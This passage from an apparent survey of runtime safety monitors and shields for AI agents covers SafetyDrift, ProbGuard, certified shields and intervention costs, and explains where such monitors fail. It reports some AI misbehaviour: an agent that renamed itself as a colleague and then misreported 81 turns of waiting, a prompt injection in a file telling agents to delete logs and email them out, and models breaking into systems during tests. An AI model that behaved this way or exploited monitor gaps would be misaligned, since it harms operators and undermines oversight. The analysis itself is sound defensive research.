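Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" if the risk of a violation within five steps is above 85%. The risky state falls just short at 83%, but it would qualify over six steps. This definition is much looser than the one used so far, since 12% of runs from that state would still be safe after six steps and a different agent might do better.

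### SafetyDrift's results

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, five to ten times each. This produced 357 runs with an average of 8.3 steps. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest. The results varied enormously between categories:

| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Risk within five steps |
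|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 (100%) | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 (80%) | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 (4%) | Below 5% from any state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 (3%) | Below 5% from any state |

Mild states in communication tasks pass the 85% threshold by 0.1 percentage points, so the result could have changed if a few runs had gone differently.

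When all task categories share one chain, a mild state looks more dangerous than a critical one, with a five-step risk of 46.3% compared with 29.5%. This happens because mild states occurred mostly in communication tasks, where a violation soon followed, while critical states occurred in every category. SafetyDrift therefore uses a separate chain for each category.

Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chains from 285 runs and tested the monitor on the other 72, 38 of which contained a violation. They compared it with a keyword filter and with Claude Haiku, which judged each action.

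| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 19 of 34 (55.9%) |
| Judge that sees one action | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
| Judge that sees the three latest actions | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |
| SafetyDrift | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

SafetyDrift raised its alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Each check takes very little computation because it only looks up a number in a table.

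### Why the model predicts that every agent fails

Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. This follows from the design of their model, in which "violated" is the only state that a run can never leave. If a run cannot end in any other way, even a tiny risk per step makes an eventual violation certain. The paper notes that real agents finish their tasks and stop, and 171 of its 357 runs (48%) ended without a violation.

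We can add a safe ending to the example. Suppose that at each step the run stays in the risky state with probability 0.5, finishes safely with probability 0.2 and breaks a rule with probability 0.3. The eventual risk is then

$$0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5^2 \times 0.3 + \dots = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6$$

The chance of a violation at each step is still 0.3, but the eventual risk has fallen from 100% to 60%.

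Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives the general formula. If a run has a constant probability $e$ of a violation at each step and a total probability $h$ of ending in any way, the risk within $K$ steps is

$$\frac{e}{h}\left[1 - (1-h)^K\right]$$

and the eventual risk is $e/h$. A violation is certain only if the run cannot finish, stop safely or be stopped by a monitor. For a system-administration task, a 0.5% chance of a violation and an 11.5% chance of finishing at each step would give an eventual risk of about 4%, which matches the observed rate. Without the chance of finishing, the same 0.5% would lead to a violation in every run.

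Leaving out safe endings also inflates the risk over short periods. Out of 100 steps from the risky state in the second example, 50 stay in that state, 30 break a rule and 20 finish safely. A chain with no finished state leaves out the 20, so the estimated chance of staying becomes 50/80 and the chance of breaking a rule becomes 30/80. The estimated risk of breaking a rule within five steps is then 90%, but the true risk is 58%. SafetyDrift's figures for communication tasks are unaffected because no run there ended safely, but its figures for data handling are probably too high.

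Published evaluations rarely include enough data to make the correction. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 79 counted running out of budget as a failure. None reported everything needed to estimate all the competing risks.

### Predicting the task or the run

SafetyDrift's detection rate may come almost entirely from knowing the task category. The monitor worked best with an alarm threshold of about 40–50%, but the predicted risk in the two technical categories never reached 5%, so at that setting it could not raise an alarm in them. Dhodapkar and Pishori split their runs so that the test set kept the proportions of the whole, which implies that 36 of the 38 violating test runs and 4 of the 34 safe ones came from communication and data handling. An alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling run would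 therefore have detected 36 violations and flagged 4 safe runs, the same as SafetyDrift, with more warning. The test provides little evidence that tracking the agent's state added anything.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in monitors that predict whether an agent will fail its task. Researchers usually score these monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one example, an agent attempted two software repairs ten times each. It succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate scores 0.90 across the 20 runs without using any information about individual runs. Within either task, it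 scores 0.5 because it gives every run the same risk score.

The gap between overall and within-task scores was just as wide in a set of 80,036 coding runs. A predictor based only on how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks. A predictor that used the first five turns scored 0.686 overall and 0.543 within tasks, and its within-task score rose to 0.653 after 20 turns. In another set with 17 models, failures were harder to predict for stronger models, and scores for the two strongest were below 0.5.

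*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports one of the best overall scores, up to 0.94, for a method that builds small state machines from logs. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method, it scored 0.507 within tasks after one turn. Safety violations may be easier to predict than task failures because they often require particular tools. To show this, researchers would need to compare runs of the same task with and without violations. They can't do this for SafetyDrift's communication tasks because every run had a violation.

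### What the labels leave out

SafetyDrift's rules depend on which tool an agent called but not on what it sent. If an agent reads sensitive customer emails, removes every personal detail and sends the clean summary to an outside address, this still counts as a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. Many of these tasks, such as writing to a client, require the agent to send something, so finishing the job normally after reading a sensitive file may count as a violation by definition. This could explain why all 100 runs had violations.

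If every run in a category contains a violation, the eventual risk is 100% from the first step, so the five-step risk measures only how soon the violation comes. An elevated state scores higher than a mild one because the agent is closer to pressing "send", not because it has lost a chance to avoid harm.

The labels also give SafetyDrift an advantage over the other monitors, because it uses the same rules that define a violation in the test. A judge that correctly passed a harmless email would be marked as missing a violation if the email counted as a leak under those rules.

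Tool names can understate danger as well as exaggerate it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In a log of tool names alone, these turns would look like ordinary waiting. Whether the wait would ever end depended on who had received the message, which the tool names would not show.

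The log often contains the missing information. The same researchers used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that 72% contained evidence against the agents' mistake before the run failed. An abstraction that keeps only tool names would probably discard much of this evidence.

### When history still matters

A Markov chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. SafetyDrift's runs failed a statistical test of this assumption. A model that used only the current state predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous state raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%.

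Dhodapkar and Pishori chose the simpler model because it takes less compute to run. To check whether this made detection worse, they also built a monitor that remembered one more step, and its detection and false-alarm rates were identical. They take this as a sign that the extra memory has no practical benefit. But we would also expect identical rates if the alarms depended mostly on the task category, which memory does not change.

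An abstraction can also predict more accurately without being better. Removing data sensitivity from the state raised accuracy on the test runs from 74.0% to 80.9%, but the monitor could then no longer distinguish an agent that had read passwords from one that had read a public web page.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes that developers reject a chain unless it passes two tests. The first checks whether the chain predicts how long successful runs take, and the second checks whether adding the previous state improves the model enough to justify the extra complexity. In 15 sets of artificial runs where history mattered, every chain passed the first test and failed the second, so a chain can predict when runs will finish but still be wrong about the sequence of states that leads there. The method has separate end states for success and failure, which avoids SafetyDrift's problem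 with eventual risk. The paper's experiments used only artificial runs, so we don't know how many real agents would pass.

Developers can also have a program learn which steps to group together. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with logs from 39 models on four benchmarks. It first trained a neural network to predict failure, then built state machines that averaged between 5 and 32 states, depending on the benchmark. The state machines kept about 91% of the network's score for ranking risky moments above safe ones. With the false-alarm rate set at about 10%, the network itself detected 56% to 93% of failed runs. But these scores combine different tasks, so part of what the network learns may be which tasks are hard.

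### Whose behaviour the logs describe

All 357 of SafetyDrift's main runs came from one model, Claude Sonnet. Dhodapkar and Pishori added 19 runs with Claude Haiku and found similar patterns. For example, Haiku's chance of moving from a mild state to a violation was 11.6% per step, compared with 11.9% for Sonnet on the same tasks. But 19 runs is only about five per category, and both models come from the same company.

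*Automata from Agent Traces* gives somewhat broader evidence that the environment shapes an agent's path. One state machine, built from the logs of four models on customer-service tasks, could reproduce each model's runs. The models therefore moved between the same states, though possibly at different rates, and the risk depends on those rates. If a second model broke a rule from the first example's risky state with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, its five-step risk would be 41% instead of 83%. A company that changes its model would need new logs before it could trust the old probabilities.

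### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that builds its states from the yes-or-no facts in a safety rule. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether ten minutes have passed. ProbGuard counts the robot's moves between combinations of these facts, just as SafetyDrift counts moves between risk levels.

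It also adds one to the count of every possible move, including those that never occurred. If a state appeared 20 times and has three possible successors, a danger that never followed it gets a probability of $(0+1)/(20+3)$, or about 4%, instead of zero. Baheri and Wei show why zero would be a bad estimate: a shield that trusted the plain counts certified no risk at all, yet an adversarial agent caused harm in every trial. (The next section covers bounds that allow for such agents.)

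A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a chain, then calculates the probability that the run will stay safe from its current state. If that probability falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The calculation covers an unlimited number of future steps, so it is useful only if runs can end safely. Otherwise, the probability of staying safe would be zero for every state from which danger is possible.

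Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, ProbGuard prevented nearly all unsafe runs but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than 80%. The warning gave a much better balance between safety and task completion, but this result doesn't show whether alarms generally help anyone act in time.

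ProbGuard also monitored Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model, in seven simulated traffic scenarios. It warned of every violation, up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but at the threshold that produced this figure, it also flagged every safe run. With a threshold that caused no false alarms, the longest warning was 15.84 seconds, and in three scenarios the warning was less than one second. Warning times mean little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because an alarm that is always on would give the longest warning.

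Both experiments estimated their chains from only 30 runs per task or scenario. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that estimating the true probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. The household agent also ran at a temperature of zero, so its 30 runs of each task may have been very similar and given less information than 30 independent runs. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover only sampling error, and it would not apply if the chosen facts left out something that affects the outcome, such as a pan of oil on the stove.

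## Can a safety bound hold for any agent in the same environment?

The probabilities in the previous section apply only to the agent that produced the logs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) accept the same limitation for their proposal in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. When the model changes, engineers have to re-estimate the safety probabilities from new runs. To hold across models, a bound would have to depend only on things that stay the same, such as the environment, the permitted actions and the definition of harm.

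Ali Baheri and Peng Wei derive such a bound in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). They use logs to decide which actions to forbid in which situations. The bound is an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps, and it holds for any agent that keeps to the remaining actions, even a malicious one.

The list of permitted actions is a shield, and shields have long been independent of the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues, who brought shields to reinforcement learning, computed them from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, so they could work with any learning program. Baheri and Wei's contribution is to build the shield from ordinary logs, because language agents rarely come with a model of their environment. They don't claim credit for making shields independent of the agent.

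### States, actions and four assumptions

Engineers first choose a short list of yes-or-no facts, or predicates, such as "the agent has write access" or "an irreversible call has run". The answers make up the state. Engineers also sort tool calls into a fixed catalogue of action types. One of these, HALT, ends the run and hands control to a person. A table has one row for each pair of state and action, and each row gives the probability of every possible next state.

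The method rests on four assumptions:

1. Once we know the state and the action, the rest of the transcript tells us nothing more about the next state.
2. Harm is permanent, so a run never leaves an unsafe state.
3. HALT is available in every other state and is always safe.
4. The probabilities do not depend on which agent chose the action.

The first assumption restricts the environment but not the agent, which may use its whole transcript to choose an action. SafetyDrift's runs failed the similar test described in the previous section, but that test didn't hold the action fixed, so the agent's memory could explain the failure.

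Engineers must also list every state that could follow each action, though they do not need to know how likely each state is. Listing extra states only loosens the bound, but leaving out a possible state invalidates it.

### The most harmful permitted agent

Let $D(s)$ be the actions permitted in state $s$, and let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of harm within $k$ steps that any permitted agent could cause. $V_k$ is always 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. In all other states, $V_0$ is 0 and

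$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s')$$

This calculation resembles the earlier one for the safety value function, except that the maximum now finds the most harmful policy instead of the safest. Under the first assumption, an agent that remembers the whole transcript cannot predict the next state any better than one that knows only the current state, so it cannot do more harm.

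The true probabilities $P$ are unknown. Baheri and Wei estimate each row from the logs and then consider every set of probabilities close enough to the estimate. "Close enough" means that the absolute differences add up to no more than

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{(2^m - 2)R}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations used for the row, $m$ is the number of possible next states, $R$ is the number of rows, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the range for at least one row misses the truth. With two possible next states, 200 rows, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 observations,

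$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1000} \ln \frac{2 \times 200}{0.05}} \approx 0.134$$

Raising one outcome's probability lowers the other's by the same amount, so each can change by at most half of $\beta$. A harm that never occurred in 1,000 observations therefore still counts as up to 6.7% likely in one step.

Suppose an agent starts with read-only access and can always obtain write access in one step. With write access, it can run a clean-up tool that either works normally or destroys a protected file. The logs contain 1,000 clean-ups, none of them harmful. If we use 6.7% as the chance of harm from each clean-up, the recursion gives these bounds:

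| Steps left | From read-only access | From write access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 13.0% | 18.8% |

Over ten clean-ups, the bound would be about 50%, even though nobody has ever seen the tool do damage.

Much of this caution comes from the choice of formula, which suits any set of probabilities but is loose for rare events. If the Markov assumption holds, we could instead use the exact bound from the earlier section on restarts, and share $\delta$ equally among the 200 rows. For a harm that never occurred, the two methods give:

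| Observations | Baheri and Wei's formula | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 0.08% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 0.008% |

Limiting the risk to 0.1% per step would take about 4.5 million observations of the row with the paper's formula, or about 8,300 with the exact bound. At 0.1% per step, the risk over 300 steps could still be 26%.

Ordinary logs also create a statistical problem, because earlier results affect how often an agent uses a tool. For example, an agent might stop using a tool after one bad result. Baheri and Wei therefore fix $n$ for each row before seeing any data and use exactly the first $n$ results. The agent can't choose which results count, because each one's place in the sequence is fixed before it occurs. If a row has fewer than $n$ results, the method allows any probabilities over the listed next states. Existing logs are harder to use, because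 choosing $n$ after seeing the counts would bring the problem back.

### The guarantee

To get the certified bound, written $\bar V$, the method replaces the unknown probabilities in the recursion with the most harmful ones allowed:

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

$C_{s,a}$ is the set of probabilities within $\beta$ of the estimate. By the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every agent that respects the shield has a true risk of at most $\bar V_k(s)$, for every state and every number of steps up to the limit.

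The proof works one step at a time. If $\bar V_{k-1}$ is at least as high as the true worst case and the true probabilities are in $C_{s,a}$, then $\bar V_k$ is also at least as high as the true worst case. The 95% confidence applies to the logs rather than to individual runs, so if the logs happen to be unrepresentative, the bound could be wrong in every run.

### Choosing which actions to forbid

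A shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero but is useless. Baheri and Wei look for a shield that meets a chosen risk budget and forbids as little useful behaviour as possible. Their program starts by permitting everything. In each state, it finds the riskiest permitted action and calculates how much the bound would fall without it. It then forbids one action, favouring those that would lower the bound a lot and that a policy aimed at the task rarely uses. It repeats this until the bound is within budget, and where possible avoids making the goal unreachable.

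In the clean-up example, a budget of 5% over three steps requires the shield to forbid either obtaining write access or running the tool. Editing a settings file requires write access but not the tool, so for that task the program forbids the tool. The same logs can be used to choose the shield and to certify it, because the ranges around the probabilities do not depend on the shield.

The method is not guaranteed to find the best shield, and there may not be a single best one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of harm and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two situations, each offering an action that is certain to cause harm, and the limit is 50%. An agent that takes the harmful action after only one of the two results is within the limit, but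 an agent that takes it after both always causes harm. The shield observes only one result of the toss, so it must forbid the action in at least one of the situations, even for an agent that would take it only there.

The closest earlier method, from *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by making the agent decide in advance, with each choice, how to divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. In the example, the agent would have to assign its risk to heads or tails before the toss. Under the uncertain probabilities learned from samples, the shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. The paper also finds that shields built on plain estimates can break the safety limit. According to Baheri and Wei, that method samples each state and action from a simulator, whereas theirs uses whatever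 an agent happened to do.

### A grid with known probabilities

Baheri and Wei first tested the bound in a setting where they could calculate the true risk. An agent crosses a 7-by-7 grid from corner to corner in at most 16 steps. The central block of nine cells is unsafe, and each move has a 16% chance of slipping. Without a shield, the most harmful agent enters the block almost every time.

A shield built from 12,000 logged runs with a risk budget of 10% had a certified risk of 7.2%, compared with a true worst case of 0.9%. An agent designed to do as much harm as possible reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. The shield mostly forbids moves into the block and leaves a route around it.

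They then repeated the procedure with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, 2,500 and 12,000 runs. The true risk was below both the certified bound and the budget every time. This is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but the method's caution makes it restrictive. The first shield forbade 50.5% of the possible combinations of state and action. It would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the observations instead of only the first $n$ in each row.

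### A file system where the logs contain no harm

The second environment is a simulated file system in which the agent must get confirmation and then edit a protected production file. It can cause harm by gaining write access to the protected folder before confirmation and then writing or deleting there. It can also cause harm by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never caused harm in either way.

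Baheri and Wei compared five shields built from these logs. A competent agent completed the task 99% of the time with each of them.

| How the shield uses the logs | Certified risk | Harm by an adversarial agent | Actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the plain estimates | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than ten times | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
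| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The plain estimates gave the unseen harms a probability of zero. Baheri and Wei's method instead treated every listed result of an untried action as possible, and forbade the action if any of those results could lead to harm. It could therefore guard against a disaster that had never appeared in the logs, but only if engineers had listed that disaster as possible.

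The certified risk of 0% probably comes more from those lists than from the counts. Even after 4,000 harmless observations, the formula would still allow about a 3% chance of a listed harm in one step. For the total to be close to zero, the shield must have blocked nearly every listed route to harm. In this environment, it therefore works much like a traditional shield, which is based only on what is possible.

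### Seven agents behind one shield

Next, Baheri and Wei tested seven agents with the same shield, without recalculating it. One was the scripted agent, and the others were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two temperatures. Each agent ran 150 times, and in 39 of those runs a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked an action, the model could propose another, but the run ended after four blocked actions in a row.

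None of the 1,050 runs with the shield caused harm. Without it, the agents' rates of harm ranged from 0% to 84.7%. The paper reports five of the seven agents in detail:

| Agent | Harm without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
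| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The 3B model did better with the shield because it usually tried to gain write access before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked that step, the model often went back for the confirmation. The 1.5B model always began with the same forbidden step and never completed the task.

No agent caused harm in its 150 runs, so the 95% upper bound on each agent's rate of harm is 2%. The bound on the average rate across all seven agents is 0.29%. But the researchers wrote the simulator, chose the facts that describe it and listed the possible results, so the assumptions held largely by design. The test shows that the shield works with agents that did not produce the logs, as the theorem predicts. It provides little evidence about whether the assumptions would hold in a real company.

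The models are also small and old, but this matters less than it would in an ordinary safety test. The calculation already covers the most harmful permitted agent, so a stronger model could not exceed the bound while the assumptions held. A stronger model might be better at finding actions or results that the engineers had overlooked, but this simulator contained none.

### Testing whether the facts are sufficient

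The first assumption is the hardest to check. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state helped to predict the next one when the current state and action stayed the same. They found no significant effect in any of the 160 rows they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed confirmation from the facts recorded in the state, the test found that the next state depended on the previous one in four of seven rows. The test can therefore detect a missing fact, but it cannot prove that the list of facts is complete.

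The method can allow for some dependence on history. Let $\eta$ be the largest total difference that history can make to the probabilities in any row. Over $T$ steps, the bound then rises by at most $T\eta/2$. The largest difference measured in the file system was 0.084, and the limit was ten steps. If that difference were real, the increase could be as much as

$$\frac{10 \times 0.084}{2} = 0.42$$

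or 42 percentage points. Random variation alone could easily produce a measured difference of 0.084, so there may be no dependence at all. But to keep the increase below one percentage point, $\eta$ would have to be no more than 0.002, and a test this noisy could not confirm that. The actual increase may be much smaller where the shield has closed every listed route to harm.

### What the map of dangerous states means

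The calculation gives every state a certified risk, so it produces a map of dangerous states as well as a shield. A high value means that some permitted agent might cause harm from that state, not that failure is unavoidable. The map resembles Mitchell's maximal backward reachable set, from which some input leads to failure, rather than the unavoidable-failure set $U$. Because HALT is always safe, $U$ contains nothing beyond the failure set, which is the safe-stop problem again. The map can't show where failure becomes unavoidable, but it can help a developer decide where to restrict an agent.

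The earlier database example violates the safe-stop assumption because the only backup expires if the agent halts after dropping the tables. Unless HALT also freezes pending deletions, engineers would have to count dropping the tables as the harm itself. The shield would then guard against that step, but once the tables were dropped, it would treat the data as lost and would not help recover it.

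### When the bound carries over to a new agent

The fourth assumption, that the probabilities do not depend on the agent, can fail when one action type covers many commands. A file system responds to the same command in the same way whoever sends it, but agents may choose different commands within a type. Suppose "delete a file" is one type, and the agent that produced the logs deleted a protected file once in 1,000 deletions. With the numbers used above, the method would put the risk of each deletion at no more than about 6.8%. If a new agent chose protected files half the time, that bound would be wrong. Engineers can fix this by separating "delete a protected file" from "delete another file", but they would need to make such a distinction for every argument that affects safety, as Baheri and Wei acknowledge.

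People can also respond differently to different agents. If an agent asks a manager for approval, a persuasive model may get it more often than the model that produced the logs. The paper excludes environments that adapt to the agent's identity, but a manager who responds to better arguments would cause the same problem.

Some facts are hard to check. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that must keep payments below a daily cap and must not email personal information to unapproved recipients. Software can add up the payments exactly, but only a fallible judge, such as another language model, can decide whether an email contains personal information. Baheri and Wei's bound doesn't include that judge's mistakes. Ray also proves that no filter that decides before each action can enforce certain rules, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation".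 The filter must allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come.

The agent must also have no way to act except through the shield. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) states this condition for a different guarantee that covers every agent. In that system, the agent attaches to each tool call a proof that the call respects an agreed contract, and a small program checks the proof before the call runs. If the agent could also delete messages directly while a tool was reading the mailbox, the tool's result would depend on the agent. Such direct access would also violate Baheri and Wei's fourth assumption. Ciliberto and colleagues also distinguish the system's records from the world those records describe. For example, a recorded payment may be within budget even though the seller has charged extra fees.

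Tools that run code are hard to cover with any fixed catalogue of actions. Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that once a code interpreter is approved, a dangerous program can get through as its input. They prove that, in general, no algorithm can decide whether an agent will run such a program. With limits on memory and time, the question becomes decidable but can still take an impractical amount of computation. For Baheri and Wei's shield, the possible results of "run code" include everything the code could do. If the code could erase the only copy of a database, the shield would probably have to forbid the action or give only a weak bound.

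Engineers can avoid judging the code by restricting what it can reach. On a machine with no network connection and no access to protected files, no program can leak or delete those files. But the engineers have to be right about what the machine can reach. In Anthropic's security tests, for example, models broke into real organisations' systems. A list of possible results that assumed the machines were offline would have left out those break-ins, so the bound would not have covered them.

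## Does knowing that a state is dangerous help anyone act in time?

An alarm during a run can be correct but useless. To decide whether to act on it, an operator needs to know whether failure is coming, whether any available action would prevent it, and whether acting would do more good than harm. In the earlier database example, an alarm with one hour left on the backup would be correct, but it wouldn't help if no operator was on call. An alarm can also do harm. If the agent is 90 minutes into a two-hour restore begun with three hours left, an intervention that makes it start again will cause the loss that the alarm warned of.

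### Robots: could an alarm have changed the outcome?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) examined this with simulated robot arms in *RESCUE*. They ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on object-handling tasks and saved the full state of the simulator and the controller every eight or ten steps. Of 1,562 runs, 262 failed, all by running out of time after 220 steps.

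The team then restored 10,083 of the saved states and started 128,340 continuations, called branches. In some branches, the robot carried on. In others, it first followed a fixed recovery script: pause, lower and release anything it was gripping, pull the arm back, then try again. Neither option gave the robot extra time.

A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate from it was at least 50%. The last recoverable state in a run is called the run's recoverability horizon. This boundary is much looser than a point of no return, because a robot past it might still succeed 40% of the time.

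| Controller and conditions | Failed runs | Had a recoverable state if the robot carried on | Had one with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, varied tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failed runs had a state recoverable in at least one of the two ways. In the 13 runs that had a horizon both with and without the script, the script moved the horizon later by a median of 40 steps. In the last two rows, the same script made recovery less likely. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues conclude that recoverability depends on both the state and the intervention. This is consistent with the earlier point that "unavoidable" depends on who may act and how, applied here to robotics.

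How recoverability changes over time also depends on the intervention. In a study of 20 failed runs, the script's probability of success sometimes rose again later in the run, and in eight runs the rise was more than chance would explain. An alarm can therefore come too early for a particular intervention, as well as too late.

### When false alarms cost more than failures

The same team calculated when it is worthwhile to stop a run and reset the robot. They assigned a penalty of 1 to each reset and scaled the penalty for time so that a typical successful run incurs 0.1. A robot that times out has to be reset anyway, so an early alarm saves only the time left before the timeout, while a false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded.

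Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail, $S$ the average saving per failed run, and $L$ the average cost of a false alarm. Stopping breaks even when total savings equal total losses, which gives the highest affordable false-alarm rate:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{S}{L}$$

For OpenVLA-OFT on the varied tasks, about 137 of every 1,000 runs fail. A detector that stopped every failing run immediately would save 220 steps per failure, equivalent to 0.227 resets, or about 31 resets in total. Each false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, so false alarms in 25 of the 863 successful runs, or 2.9%, would cancel the savings. This break-even rate depends on when the false alarms occur, and ranges from 2.0% to 3.3% across the two controllers on the varied tasks.

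Real monitors need a lower false-alarm rate to break even because they miss some failures and detect others late. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average not until step 133. This lowered its break-even false-alarm rate to 1.0%, while its actual rate was 7.3%. On the varied tasks, the researchers could not show that any monitor they tested improved on never intervening. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the overhead from alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but still did not produce a clear gain.

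Standard measures would have hidden this result. The monitors passed on detection and timing measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but on the cost measure they passed in none of 15. Because every failed run lasted 220 steps, a score that only counted steps could perfectly separate failed runs from successful runs.

However, the 2.0–3.3% limit applies only when failures do little damage. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to ten resets, and stopping immediately always prevented that damage, the same calculation would allow a false-alarm rate of about 57%. The limit is therefore of little use for judging an agent that might delete a company's last backup.

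### Software agents: interruptions that break good runs

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with language agents. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether an agent would fail. It was very good at distinguishing failures from successes, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

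Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without a critic, $r$ the share of those that interruptions rescue, and $d$ the share of successful runs that interruptions break. The change in the success rate is

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a trial on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, where agents do simulated household chores by typing commands, the agent failed 89% of the time. Interruptions rescued about 12% of the failures and broke about 56% of the successes, so they help only if the failure rate is above 82%. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points here. With the same rescue and breakage rates but a failure rate of 40%, it predicts a loss of 29 points.

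In the full ALFWorld test, warnings raised one agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. On HotPotQA, a set of research questions that agents usually answer correctly, the critic lowered the success rate of all three agents when the system undid their actions. The table also shows two ideal cases:

| Agent | No critic | With critic | Perfect prediction | Better of two full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
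| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Nearly all of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded almost at once. A single rollback often led an agent to abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered more interruptions.

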